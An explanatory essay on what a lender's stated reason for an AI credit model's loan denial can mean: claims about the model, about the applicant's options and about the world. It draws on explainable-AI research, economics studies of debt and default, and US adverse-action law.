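# Causal and Correlational Explanations of a Loan Denial by an AI System

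## One denied loan and three meanings of "because"

Banks and other lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan, and they accept or refuse people largely based on that estimate. Lenders usually give a reason for a refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes how US credit law requires one. The stock phrases are short and sound like causes, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but the models learn from correlations between facts about past borrowers and trouble with repayment. An explanation of a denial is causal if it names something that made a difference to the decision and correlational if it names something that refused applicants merely tend to have in common, and the same wording can express either kind.

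Dana is an invented applicant. She earns $5,000 a month before tax and pays $2,250 a month on her debts, so her debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is 45%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines DTI as monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income, and its *What is a debt-to-income ratio?* adds that limits differ between lenders and loan products. Dana's lender sets its limit at 40%. WTOP's *What Is Debt-to-Income Ratio?* (2026), a consumer guide, lists 44% to 50% as a range in which borrowers may struggle to get approval.

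Dana's credit report also shows seven hard inquiries from the past year, each recorded when a lender checked her file to decide on an application. Most scoring models consider how recently and how often a person has applied for credit, according to the CFPB's *What is a credit inquiry?* The lender turns her down and gives one reason in its letter: "Your debt-to-income ratio is too high."

### From an application to a refusal

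The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for its bank examiners, describes how card lenders build their models. A modeller collects past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, where "badly" often means a payment 90 days late or a debt the lender wrote off. The sample also includes about 750 applicants whom the lender rejected. These people never had the loan, so the modeller has to guess how they would have done. The modeller then keeps a small set of characteristics, out of possibly hundreds recorded, that best separates good accounts from bad ones. The FDIC lists current indebtedness and the pursuit of new credit among the common choices, so either of Dana's weak points could have led to her denial.

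The finished model turns an applicant's figures into a probability of default. Many lenders use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. A toy version with DTI as its only input might look like this, with DTI in percentage points:

*z* = −4.6 + 0.06 × DTI

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Dana's DTI of 45% gives *z* = −1.9 and a default probability of 13%. To decide, the lender needs a threshold, say 10%. In this model a DTI of 40% gives a default probability of almost exactly 10%, so refusing anyone above a 10% risk in effect means refusing anyone with a DTI above 40%. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write the same two steps in general form, where *h*(*x*) is the probability of a good outcome for a person with features *x*, and the lender accepts when *h*(*x*)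 ≥ *t*. Dana's *h*(*x*) is 0.87 and *t* is 0.90.

The modeller never has to find out why indebted people default. It is enough that they default more often than other people and continue to do so after the lender starts using the model.

### Seeing a high DTI and setting one

Two quantities are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. In the sense that matters for Dana, X causes Y if an intervention that sets X to a different value would change Y.

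*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the gap with a lawn sprinkler. The time of year affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. If a farmer looks up all the days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, those days will come mostly from certain months and have the rain typical of those months. If the farmer instead sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the setting gives no information about the month and doesn't affect the rain. The probability of slippery pavement is usually written *p*(slippery | sprinkler) in the first case and *p*(slippery | do(sprinkler)) in the second, and the two generally differ.

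Two invented lenders show the same gap. Lender A refuses anyone with a high DTI, meaning above 40%, and ignores inquiries. Lender B refuses anyone with many recent inquiries, meaning six or more, and DTI is not among its model's inputs at all. Lender B is something of a caricature. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, puts the share of inquiries in that score at less than 10%, and no sensible lender would rely on them alone. The simplicity is useful, though, because it leaves no doubt about what each model did. Suppose applicants divide up as follows:

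| Applicants | Share | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High DTI and many inquiries (Dana) | 40% | refuses | refuses |
| Neither | 40% | approves | approves |
| High DTI only | 10% | refuses | approves |
| Many inquiries only | 10% | approves | refuses |

The lenders agree on 80% of applicants, and both refuse Dana. Half of all applicants have a high DTI, and four-fifths of that half also have many inquiries. Lender B therefore refuses 80% of high-DTI applicants and 20% of everyone else without using DTI. An analyst who had B's decisions and the applicants' DTIs, but no access to the model, would find a strong correlation between them and might well conclude that B refuses people because of their debts.

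An intervention breaks the pattern. Take every application, overwrite the DTI field with 45% and leave all the other fields alone. Lender A now refuses everybody, while Lender B refuses the same half of applicants as before. Overwrite the field with 30% instead, and A approves everybody while B still refuses that same half. In the notation of the sprinkler:

- P(B refuses | high DTI) = 0.8 and P(B refuses | low DTI) = 0.2
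- P(B refuses | do(high DTI)) = P(B refuses | do(low DTI)) = 0.5

The same approach works on a single application. Changing Dana's DTI from 45% to 39% in the file turns A's refusal into an approval but leaves B's refusal unchanged. Changing her inquiries from seven to two reverses only B's decision.

This exercise changes a number in a file, while Dana's actual debt stays the same. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true features from the inputs plugged into the algorithm. The inputs cause the output, and working out how they do so requires no theory of how income, debt and inquiries affect one another in people's lives. The test is therefore easy for anyone who has the model, but Dana does not have it.

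### A reason that convinces and a reason that is true

Suppose both lenders send Dana the same letter about her DTI. Lender B need not be lying, because someone there may have drafted its reasons by comparing the people it refuses with those it accepts. Of the people it refuses, 80% have a high DTI, compared with 20% of those it accepts.

Research on language software has terms for this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The letter is equally plausible from A and B because its wording, the applicant and her debts are the same in both cases, but it is faithful only when it comes from A.

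Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and wrongly believes that it shows how the model reached that prediction. The judge would have been more wary of an implausible explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers cannot measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. A person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility instead. Testing whether explanations are useful does not measure faithfulness either. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because the nicer-looking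 highlights would accompany the right answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

That seems right for anyone affected by the decision. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues for it using the example of Nora, a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. Nora wants an explanation with a factual basis, not a "just-so story" that arranges events into something sensible.

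Faithfulness looks like a yes-or-no matter with Lenders A and B because each uses a single input. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer a graded standard. They expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation short of the model itself leaves something out. In a model with forty inputs, DTI might account for a small part of a refusal, and methods such as Shapley values are designed to estimate how much.

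### What Dana might take the sentence to mean

Even if the letter is faithful, Dana still has more to work out, because "your debt-to-income ratio is too high" can express three different claims, and the test on the file settles only one of them.

**The claim about the model** is that changing this input, with the others held fixed, would change the model's output. Overwriting the DTI field tests it directly. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example that this definition handles poorly. Its invented Old Boys' Club Bank runs a credit check on men and rejects everyone else outright. Bob has bad credit and the bank refuses him. With good credit he would have got the loan, so his credit explains the refusal. Alice also has bad credit, and the bank refuses her too. Improving her credit in the file changes nothing, since the bank rejects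 women anyway. Changing her gender changes nothing either, since the bank would then run the check and she would fail it. Neither input makes a difference on its own, yet something produced the refusal. The paper considers changing sets of factors together, and also traces which part of the rule produced Alice's refusal. The bank never checked her credit, so the trace leads to gender, though "bad credit" would have looked perfectly reasonable in her letter.

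**The claim about the applicant's options** is that a real change in her finances would lead to approval. People naturally hear explanations this way, and some explanations encourage it, such as the one in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that tells an applicant an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old who learns that her account balance of $4,000 is too low and that $14,000 would be enough. She plans to earn a bit more and save for two years. She assumes that having a higher income and being older won't change the result, but the explanation doesn't guarantee this.

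An applicant cannot simply edit one field in the file. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a man who needs a higher income. If he changes jobs to get it, his length of employment drops, and a model that also uses length of employment may reject him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both figures improve, and he may need less extra income than the explanation suggested. On paper, Dana can similarly bring her DTI down to 40% by cutting her payments to $2,000 a month or by raising her income to $5,625, but the steps she takes to do either may also change other parts of her application.

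**The claim about the world** is that the stated factor makes people more likely to default. DTI has an obvious mechanism, since someone who pays 45% of her income to creditors has less left over when the car breaks down. Experimenting with the lender's model can't show whether the effect is real or how large it is, because those are questions about borrowers.

A model can rely heavily on an input that has no such effect. The input may be a proxy, which predicts default because it is correlated with something else that matters. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes a test for proxies using the credit records of 301,536 people. Federal Reserve staff built a scoring model and then re-estimated it on a sample from a single age group, where an input that merely stood in for age should lose most of its weight. The length of a person's credit history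 turned out to be partly a proxy for age, but it also predicted repayment strongly in its own right, which suggests that being a proxy is often a matter of degree.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case, a loan model in which age has no relationship with default. The model uses age only to subtract age-related noise from other inputs that do predict default. Changing the age field would change the score, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that age affects creditworthiness or is even correlated with it. Afroogh and colleagues hold that explanation methods by default explain the model, not the world, and that words like "reasons" and "decision factors" lead people to forget this.

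### Each claim true on its own

With Lender A, all three claims may well be true. The model uses Dana's DTI, cutting her payments would get her the loan, and heavy payments probably raise her risk. Cases like this are common enough that people seldom separate the claims. But each claim can be true without the others, and a few changes to Dana's story are enough to isolate each one.

*Only the claim about the model is true.* Lender B writes to Dana, accurately this time, that she has too many recent credit inquiries. If her file showed two inquiries, B would approve her. But Dana needs the loan this month, and paying off debts or earning more will not remove an inquiry. Hard inquiries stay on a credit report for up to two years, according to FICO's consumer site, myFICO, although FICO's own scores stop counting them after one. An inquiry also doesn't cause anyone to default, since it takes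 no money from the applicant. FICO reports that people with six or more inquiries can be up to eight times as likely to declare bankruptcy as people with none, but this compares different people, and those with six or more may have sought credit because they were already short of money.

*Only the claim about her options is true.* A different lender uses credit card balances and has no DTI field, but still cites Dana's DTI as the reason in its letter. Dana uses savings to pay off a card that costs her $250 a month, which lowers her monthly payments to $2,000 and her DTI to 40%. The lender approves her, but only because the same payment cleared the card balance. Suppose also that insecure work leads to default among these borrowers, and that people in insecure work tend to carry more debt, but the debt itself adds nothing to the risk. Then Dana is exactly as likely to default as before.

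König and colleagues call this kind of change "gaming", meaning that it alters the prediction but not the true outcome. They call a change that alters the outcome itself "improvement". In their example, a job applicant can earn a master's degree in software engineering or run a tool that posts automatic daily updates to a public code page. Either may raise the applicant's score in a screening model, but only the degree makes the applicant a better engineer. An earlier paper, *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), traces the problem to inputs that predict the outcome without causing it, and considers such inputs abundant in machine learning. Gaming may be good enough for an applicant who just needs the money. The lender will disagree, and so might Dana if she ends up with a loan she cannot repay.

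*Only the claim about the world is true.* Lender B tells Dana that her DTI is too high, and this time heavy debt payments do cause people to default. She clears the same card, lowers her DTI to 40% and applies again the following week. Her report still shows the seven inquiries, and B refuses her again. B's model never used her DTI, so the letter was wrong about the model and useless as advice. It still convinced her because it fit what she already knew about debt.

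## How a model trained on correlations causes its own decisions

Lenders A and B both built their models from records of which borrowers defaulted and what else was true of them. Nobody at A has shown that debt makes people default. A's letter to Dana is still accurate, because changing the DTI field changes A's decision. A model built from correlations can therefore support a causal explanation of its own decisions. Most of the disagreement is about how far this argument applies.

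### A weight learned from correlation

In the toy model, the weight of 0.06 on DTI comes from training. The software searches for the numbers that best fit what happened to past borrowers, and the weight is positive because those with high DTIs defaulted more often. Why they defaulted doesn't affect the search. In one town, heavy debt payments might push people into default. In another, insecure work might lead people both to borrow more and to default, while the payments themselves do no harm. If both towns' records contain the same DTIs and defaults, training produces the same 0.06 from each.

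After training, the model is a fixed rule for turning an application into a probability. Raising only the DTI field from 40% to 45% turns A's approval into a refusal, so that input is a cause of the output. This is true in both towns, although the claim about the world holds only in the first.

The correlation explains how the weight got into the rule, but the rule no longer depends on the correlation. If A opened a branch in a third town, where heavily indebted people repay as reliably as anyone else, its model would still refuse them, and a letter citing their DTIs as the reason would still be faithful.

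Actual denials show traces of such rules. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) analysed more than 30 million US applications for home purchase loans and found that denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points at a debt-to-income ratio of 50%. Households at 49% and 51% hardly differ, so the jump presumably comes from the lenders' cut-offs.

### Dana's debts and the lender's record of them

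Janzing and colleagues distinguish true features from algorithm inputs, which makes the argument precise. Normally Dana's true DTI determines the number in the DTI field, and that number helps determine the output. Overwriting the field cuts the link between Dana's finances and the input but leaves the link between the input and the output intact. The output is also distinct from Dana's actual repayment or default, since it is just a number the system produces.

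The effect of an intervention on the inputs is then simple to calculate. The analyst fixes the chosen inputs, lets the remaining inputs vary as they do among all applicants, and averages the results:

E[*Y* | do(*X*<sub>T</sub> = *x*<sub>T</sub>)] = E[*f*(*x*<sub>T</sub>, *X*<sub>rest</sub>)]

Here *f* is the model, *X*<sub>T</sub> is the inputs that the analyst sets, and *X*<sub>rest</sub> is the other inputs. Lender B's refusal rate stayed the same whatever DTI the analyst entered because the average is taken over everyone's inquiries.

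In people's lives, the money trouble that leads to default may also cause the inquiries. Inside B's computer, the inquiry count causes the prediction of default. These claims don't conflict, because they involve different variables.

The separation matters when the file contains a mistake. Suppose the lender's outdated records show Dana paying $2,250 a month toward debt, including $300 for a car loan she has already paid off. Her true DTI is 39%, but the field still contains 45%. Lender A refuses her, and its letter correctly identifies DTI as the input that made the difference, even though her true DTI is not too high. She needs to correct the record, and paying off more debt would waste her savings.

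Few readers distinguish an applicant's recorded finances from their actual finances. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who use explanations to choose what to change typically assume that the change will affect the real outcome as well as the model's output, and so mistake gaming the model for improvement. Dana's letter invites the same mistake. It can still be true of the model, but a lender that can foresee the misreading is partly responsible for it. The lender could instead write, "The DTI in your file is above the highest our model accepts," which is clumsier but harder to misread.

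### Answers that do not name a cause

Some good answers to "why was I refused?" may not be causal. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) treats an explanation as a true answer to a why-question and finds five such questions in the rejection of Nora, a job applicant. Two are about which of her features caused the rejection and which merely correlated with it. The other three are about the statistical assumptions and goal behind the algorithm, the role of the training data, and the set of measurable features used in the decision. If staff turnover is expensive, for example, the company may define a good employee as one who stays a long time, in which case Nora's rejection depends partly on that definition.

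Dana could ask a similar question. Her lender chose to refuse anyone with a risk above 10%, and she would have got the loan if the threshold had been 15%. The threshold is therefore also a cause of her refusal, though it isn't one of the model's inputs. Other answers are purely mathematical. Given the model's weights, it follows arithmetically that a 10% risk corresponds to a DTI of 40%, and nobody can intervene on that. Kasirzadeh is right that facts like this explain something. They explain why the cutoff is at a DTI of 40%, which is compatible with Dana's DTI having caused her refusal by exceeding it.

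Changing a model's input is an intervention, so tracing the effect on its output shows what causes that output, even if it shows nothing about what causes anything among job applicants. Kasirzadeh's scheme is therefore harder to accept where it counts methods that do this as a source of correlational explanations and reserves "causal" for methods that use some sort of causal modelling.

### Equal accuracy, different reasons

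A and B can be equally good at picking borrowers. Take the same four groups of applicants as before and suppose that they would default at these rates if they got the loan:

| Applicants | Share | Default rate | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High DTI and many inquiries (Dana) | 40% | 20% | refuses | refuses |
| Neither | 40% | 4% | approves | approves |
| High DTI only | 10% | 12% | refuses | approves |
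| Many inquiries only | 10% | 12% | approves | refuses |

For each lender, 5.6% of the people approved default. These results don't favour either model, although the two treat the mixed groups differently and refuse Dana for different reasons.

If people in insecure work tend to borrow more and apply for credit more often, both inputs could be proxies for insecure work, which neither lender records. Training rewards a model for fitting the data, and a model that uses a proxy can fit as well as one that uses a cause. A lender could replace A's model with B's and see no change in its losses.

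The two mixed groups at least make the difference between A and B visible. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider what happens when such cases never turn up. Their example is a model that diagnoses a lung infection from X-rays and might be relying on how the patient's body is positioned. If positioning goes along with illness in every hospital anyone can test, a model that relies on position and a model that relies on signs of the disease will make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart. Somebody has to create the missing case, for instance by altering an image to show the disease in a body positioned like a healthy patient's. This would be easy for the lenders' models, since anyone with access to them could enter an application with a high DTI and no inquiries.

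Oh and Jin also describe a real case that was easier to detect. Researchers trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different sources. The networks learned to use the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations that pointed to the markers had been faithful to the networks' behavior.

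Oh and Jin conclude from this that perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness would still not establish that a model works the way the world does. A reliability check compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares an explanation with the model. Neither check tests how the outcomes come about. A faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

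This seems correct, and it means we can't infer from Lender A's model that debt causes default. It doesn't affect the narrower argument, because Oh and Jin are writing about scientists who want to learn about nature from a model, whereas Dana wants to know what the lender did.

### A faithful reason with no connection to default

A model can also rely on an input that, unlike a proxy, doesn't correlate with default. Suppose a lender sees each applicant's card balance on the credit report (*x*<sub>1</sub>) and last month's spending on the card (*x*<sub>2</sub>). The balance includes both old debt, which the person carries from month to month, and last month's spending, which the person is about to pay off in full. People who carry a lot of old debt default, but defaulters and non-defaulters spend the same amounts, so old debt is the signal and spending is noise.

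*x*<sub>1</sub> = old debt + spending

*x*<sub>2</sub> = spending

*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = old debt

Let there be four kinds of applicant, all equally common:

| Old debt | Spending (*x*<sub>2</sub>) | Balance (*x*<sub>1</sub>) | *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | repays |
| $1,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | repays |
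| $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | defaults |
| $5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 | $5,000 | defaults |

No cut-off on the balance separates those of these people who repay from those who default, because the one who owes $7,000 repays and the one who owes $6,000 defaults. Spending alone doesn't predict default either, since half of the big spenders default and so do half of the small ones. But subtracting spending from the balance gives the exact old debt, and a lender that refuses anyone whose old debt is above $3,000 makes no mistakes.

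The lender refuses the applicant with a $6,000 balance and $1,000 of spending because the difference is $5,000. Overwriting her spending field with $6,000 reduces the difference to zero, and the lender approves her. The lender could therefore write her a faithful letter saying that her monthly card spending is too low.

That claim is true of the model, but it is worthless as advice, because if she really spent $6,000 next month, her balance would rise to $11,000 and the difference would still be $5,000. It is also false of the world, where spending has nothing to do with default.

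Haufe and colleagues use an example with the same structure and call an input like *x*<sub>2</sub> a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a suppressor as independent of the outcome but dependent on it given another input. In the table, low spending is a bad sign only when the balance is already known to be six or seven thousand dollars. Age is also a suppressor in the loan model that uses it only to correct other inputs.

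The weight on a suppressor can be large. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in *x*<sub>1</sub> only partly matches *x*<sub>2</sub>. The best linear model then gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a weight equal to −*c* × *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> times the weight on *x*<sub>1</sub>, where *c* is the correlation between that noise and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are their standard deviations. If *c* is 0.8 and *s*<sub>1</sub> is twice *s*<sub>2</sub>, the ratio is −1.6, so *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is unrelated to the outcome, gets more weight than *x*<sub>1</sub>, which carries the signal. Even a short formula with every weight visible is therefore easy to misread, because the same weights would mean that the model was adding up separate pieces of evidence if the inputs were unrelated to each other.

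Haufe and colleagues consider it a flaw when an explanation method assigns importance to a suppressor. They want a method to treat an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and they show that many popular attribution methods, as well as counterfactual explanations, violate this requirement. The requirement makes sense for a researcher studying borrowers, but it would be wrong for a letter about the lender's decision, because a method that left out spending would misdescribe how the model reached it.

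They also question whether such a model can meaningfully be said to "use" spending, since its output is statistically independent of spending. Separating true features from inputs answers the question. The output depends on the spending field but not on what people actually spend, because a real change in spending alters both fields and the two effects cancel out.

The same ambiguity affects sensitive traits. If a hiring model puts weight on sex, we can't tell from the weight alone whether the model uses sex as a sign of future performance or subtracts its influence from another input. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real data. The 2021 paper more cautiously describes their effect on explanations in practice as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

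### Does a heavy debt burden cause default?

Economists have directly studied whether debt harms borrowers. Debt and default are strongly correlated. In *Ability to repay a mortgage*, Frame, Gerardi and colleagues examined about 30 million US mortgages from 2000 to 2015, counting a borrower as in default after falling 90 days behind within three years. Among loans made between 2008 and 2011, borrowers with debt-to-income ratios (DTIs) above 43% defaulted more than four times as often as those with DTIs below 36%.

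High-DTI borrowers might also have had low credit scores or small down payments, which could explain their higher default rates. After adjusting for credit score, loan size relative to home value, and whether the loan was for a purchase or a refinancing, Frame and colleagues still found default rates 77% to 99% higher in the high-DTI group for loans made from 2004 to 2011, and 31% to 58% higher for earlier and later loans. They did not adjust for everything that might matter, such as savings or job security.

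A better test is to change people's payments and follow what happens to them. *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (Ganong and Noel, 2018) uses a natural experiment from the relief given to struggling US homeowners after the 2008 financial crisis. A government programme reduced mortgage payments to 31% of the borrower's income. People already paying less than 31% did not qualify, but the bank Chase offered them its own scheme, which usually cut payments by more. Borrowers paying 30% and 32% were in similar positions beforehand, but the one paying 30% could expect a larger cut.

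Borrowers on one side of the 31% line received payment reductions 18 percentage points larger than those on the other. Over the next two years, 31.6% of the borrowers with smaller reductions defaulted, and the rate was 6 points lower among those with larger ones. Each additional 1% off the monthly payment reduced defaults by about 1.1%. Ganong and Noel checked that default rates predicted from the borrowers' earlier characteristics did not jump at the line. The larger reductions came mostly from spreading the loan over more years, so the present value of what people owed hardly changed. In a separate comparison, borrowers who had about $30,000 more of their debt forgiven, with no difference in their payments for the first five years, defaulted just as often as the others.

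*Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (Dobbie and Song, 2019) found nearly the opposite for credit card debt. It analysed an experiment, with a sample of 78,438 people, in which a credit counselling agency offered randomly chosen borrowers a more generous repayment plan. The plan combined minimum payments up to $92 a month lower than under the standard plan with interest write-offs that took effect years later. Among the most indebted borrowers, the largest write-offs cut the bankruptcy rate by 3.5 percentage points, or a third. The lower payments brought no detectable benefit, and the largest reductions raised the bankruptcy rate by 2.3 points.

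Dobbie and Song attribute this to the length of the plans. Lower payments kept people in repayment for an extra four months on average, which gave them more time to lose a job or suffer some other misfortune. This added risk roughly cancelled out the benefit of having more cash each month.

The experiment randomised the whole package, so separating the effects of its two parts required a further assumption about borrowers who owed money to different card companies. Dobbie and Song warn against applying their results to mortgages, where people short of cash may have fewer alternatives.

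Misfortune also contributes to many mortgage defaults. Ganong and Noel's *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023) found that 70% of defaulters who owed more than their homes were worth defaulted solely because of a negative life event, and another 24% because of such an event combined with the fall in their home's value. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Falling Behind* reports that the link between a loss of income and default held regardless of the borrower's debt-to-income ratio when the loan began.

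A loss of income also raises DTI. If Dana's pay fell from $5,000 to $3,000 a month, her $2,250 in payments would take 75% of her income. Her DTI today may matter mainly because it measures how bad a month she could survive. That would fit Frame and colleagues' finding that DTI was more closely related to default among borrowers who went through the housing crash and recession.

Monthly payments seem to cause default among homeowners in difficulty, but the evidence is weaker for people with card debt. None of these studies changed the DTI of someone applying for a new loan, which is the experiment Dana's case calls for. The claim about the world in her letter is plausible, but it rests on evidence about people already struggling.

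### Where a high DTI comes from

Even if debt payments cause default, something earlier caused the payments. A person may have a high DTI because employers underpaid her, or because her parents had no wealth to pass on and she borrowed for things that other people's families paid for. When discrimination causes such differences, DTI carries its effects into the lender's decision, even if DTI is also a real cause of default.

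Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, compared 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants for mortgages in New York State in 2022. The average debt-to-income ratio (DTI) was 36.2% for white applicants and 39.1% for Black applicants. Lenders refused 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants. Rajamanickam estimates that about 77% of this gap runs through financial factors, of which DTI is the largest. That estimate needs caution because the data contained no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for denial for refused ones, so the inferred scores can reflect the lender's decision that they are supposed to help explain.

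The Federal Reserve's single-group test for proxies would not detect this kind of inherited disadvantage. If heavy payments lead to default among both Black and white borrowers, DTI keeps its weight within each group, even where past discrimination is why one group has heavier payments.

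## From the model's factors to the sentence the applicant reads

Whatever caused Dana's DTI, her lender has to explain its refusal in a line or two of a letter. The model produces only a number. The lender has to make several choices to turn that number into a sentence, and each affects how accurately the letter describes what the model did.

### From points to a reason code

Lenders A and B can explain their decisions easily because each looks at only one factor. Suppose a third lender uses a scorecard, a traditional credit model that gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. More points mean lower risk. This lender approves anyone with at least 200 points, and Dana gets 170.

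To explain the shortfall, the lender has to compare her with somebody. It could use applicants who only just passed, or it could use everyone who applied:

| Factor | Dana | Just passed (average) | Dana's gap | All applicants (average) | Dana's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTI | 40 | 55 | 15 | 65 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 45 | 20 | 46 | 21 |
| Card balances | 45 | 53 | 8 | 58 | 13 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 52 | −8 | 56 | −4 |
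| Total | 170 | 205 | 35 | 225 | 55 |

Dana loses most on her inquiries when compared with applicants who narrowly passed, and on her DTI when compared with applicants in general. A lender that gives a single reason would therefore send her a different letter depending on the comparison, even with the same model and application. US regulators accept both comparisons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the federal rule on denial notices, describes the two methods and allows any other that produces substantially similar results.

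Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favor a comparison point close to the approval line. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and she wants to know where she fell short. Their choice seems right, because the average for all applicants includes people well above the line, and Dana doesn't need to match them.

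Even the better comparison doesn't show that Dana needs to improve on both inquiries and DTI. If she matched the points of someone who just passed on inquiries alone, her total would be 190, and on DTI alone it would be 185. The lender would refuse her in either case, so a letter with two reasons would describe her case much better than a letter with one.

A large model may have hundreds of inputs, many too technical to put in a letter. Lenders therefore group related inputs and attach a stock phrase, or reason code, to each group. Researchers at Wells Fargo do this in a method that Shanklin and colleagues examine. Grouping can change how the reasons rank. If the scorecard lender counts DTI and card balances together as "level of debt", the applicant's combined gap from the people who just passed is 23 points, and debt replaces inquiries as the main reason. This is defensible because both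 factors measure debt.

Now suppose the lender groups card balances with inquiries and calls the result "excessive obligations", on the theory that people who keep applying for credit are taking on too much of it. The combined gap is 28 points, so this reason is listed first. Inquiries account for 20 of those points, but an inquiry isn't an obligation. Dana will read the phrase and think of her car loan, because the lender has given her its theory of why inquiries predict default instead of naming inquiries.

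The model scored the inquiries, and Dana may have collected her seven by shopping around for one loan, even if "excessive obligations" might accurately describe most people with that many. Citing obligations instead of inquiries also hides mistakes. If four of the seven inquiries belonged to another person with a similar name, a letter about inquiries would prompt her to check her credit report. A letter about obligations would lead her to pay down her card instead.

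### What US law asks for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, govern loan denial letters. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the loan, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant she has a right to ask for them. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help.

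Its central requirement is that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose an actual reason even when the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".

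The rule requires a lender's stated reasons to be faithful to its decision. Lender A's letter complies, but Lender B breaks the rule when it cites Dana's DTI, because its model has no DTI field. Lender B couldn't defend itself by proving that debt causes default or that applicants find the reason convincing.

The interpretation also covers decisions made in stages. If the model refuses Dana, the reasons must come from the model. If she passes the model and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same factors. If the model's result falls in a gray band and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. A lender that automatically refuses people because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy, must name that fact. The Old Boys' Club Bank, which rejects women without checking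 their credit, would therefore have to give Alice's gender as its reason, and in doing so admit to breaking the law.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. That list doesn't satisfy ECOA because it explains only the score, which may have been only part of the decision.

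The law requires much less detail about how a factor counted. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and Dana's letter could read "debt-to-income ratio". Most readers will guess the direction correctly, so the omission usually does little harm. It would do some harm at the lender that subtracts card spending from card balances to find old debt. That lender could accurately give "monthly card spending" as a reason, but almost everyone who received it would conclude that they had spent too much, when the model had counted low spending against them.

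Regulation B thus requires a true but minimal claim about the model. The lender doesn't have to show that the factor causes default or tell Dana what would get her approved.

### The closest box on the form

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders that they may not simply tick the closest match on the checklist of common reasons in the government's sample notices. In its main example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, and the lender reports "insufficient projected income". The CFPB thought that this notice would probably be unlawful even if the lender sincerely believed that the profession mattered because of what it pays, since the model used the profession and the lender inferred the link to income. For the same reason, "excessive obligations" would not be an acceptable explanation when the model used credit inquiries.

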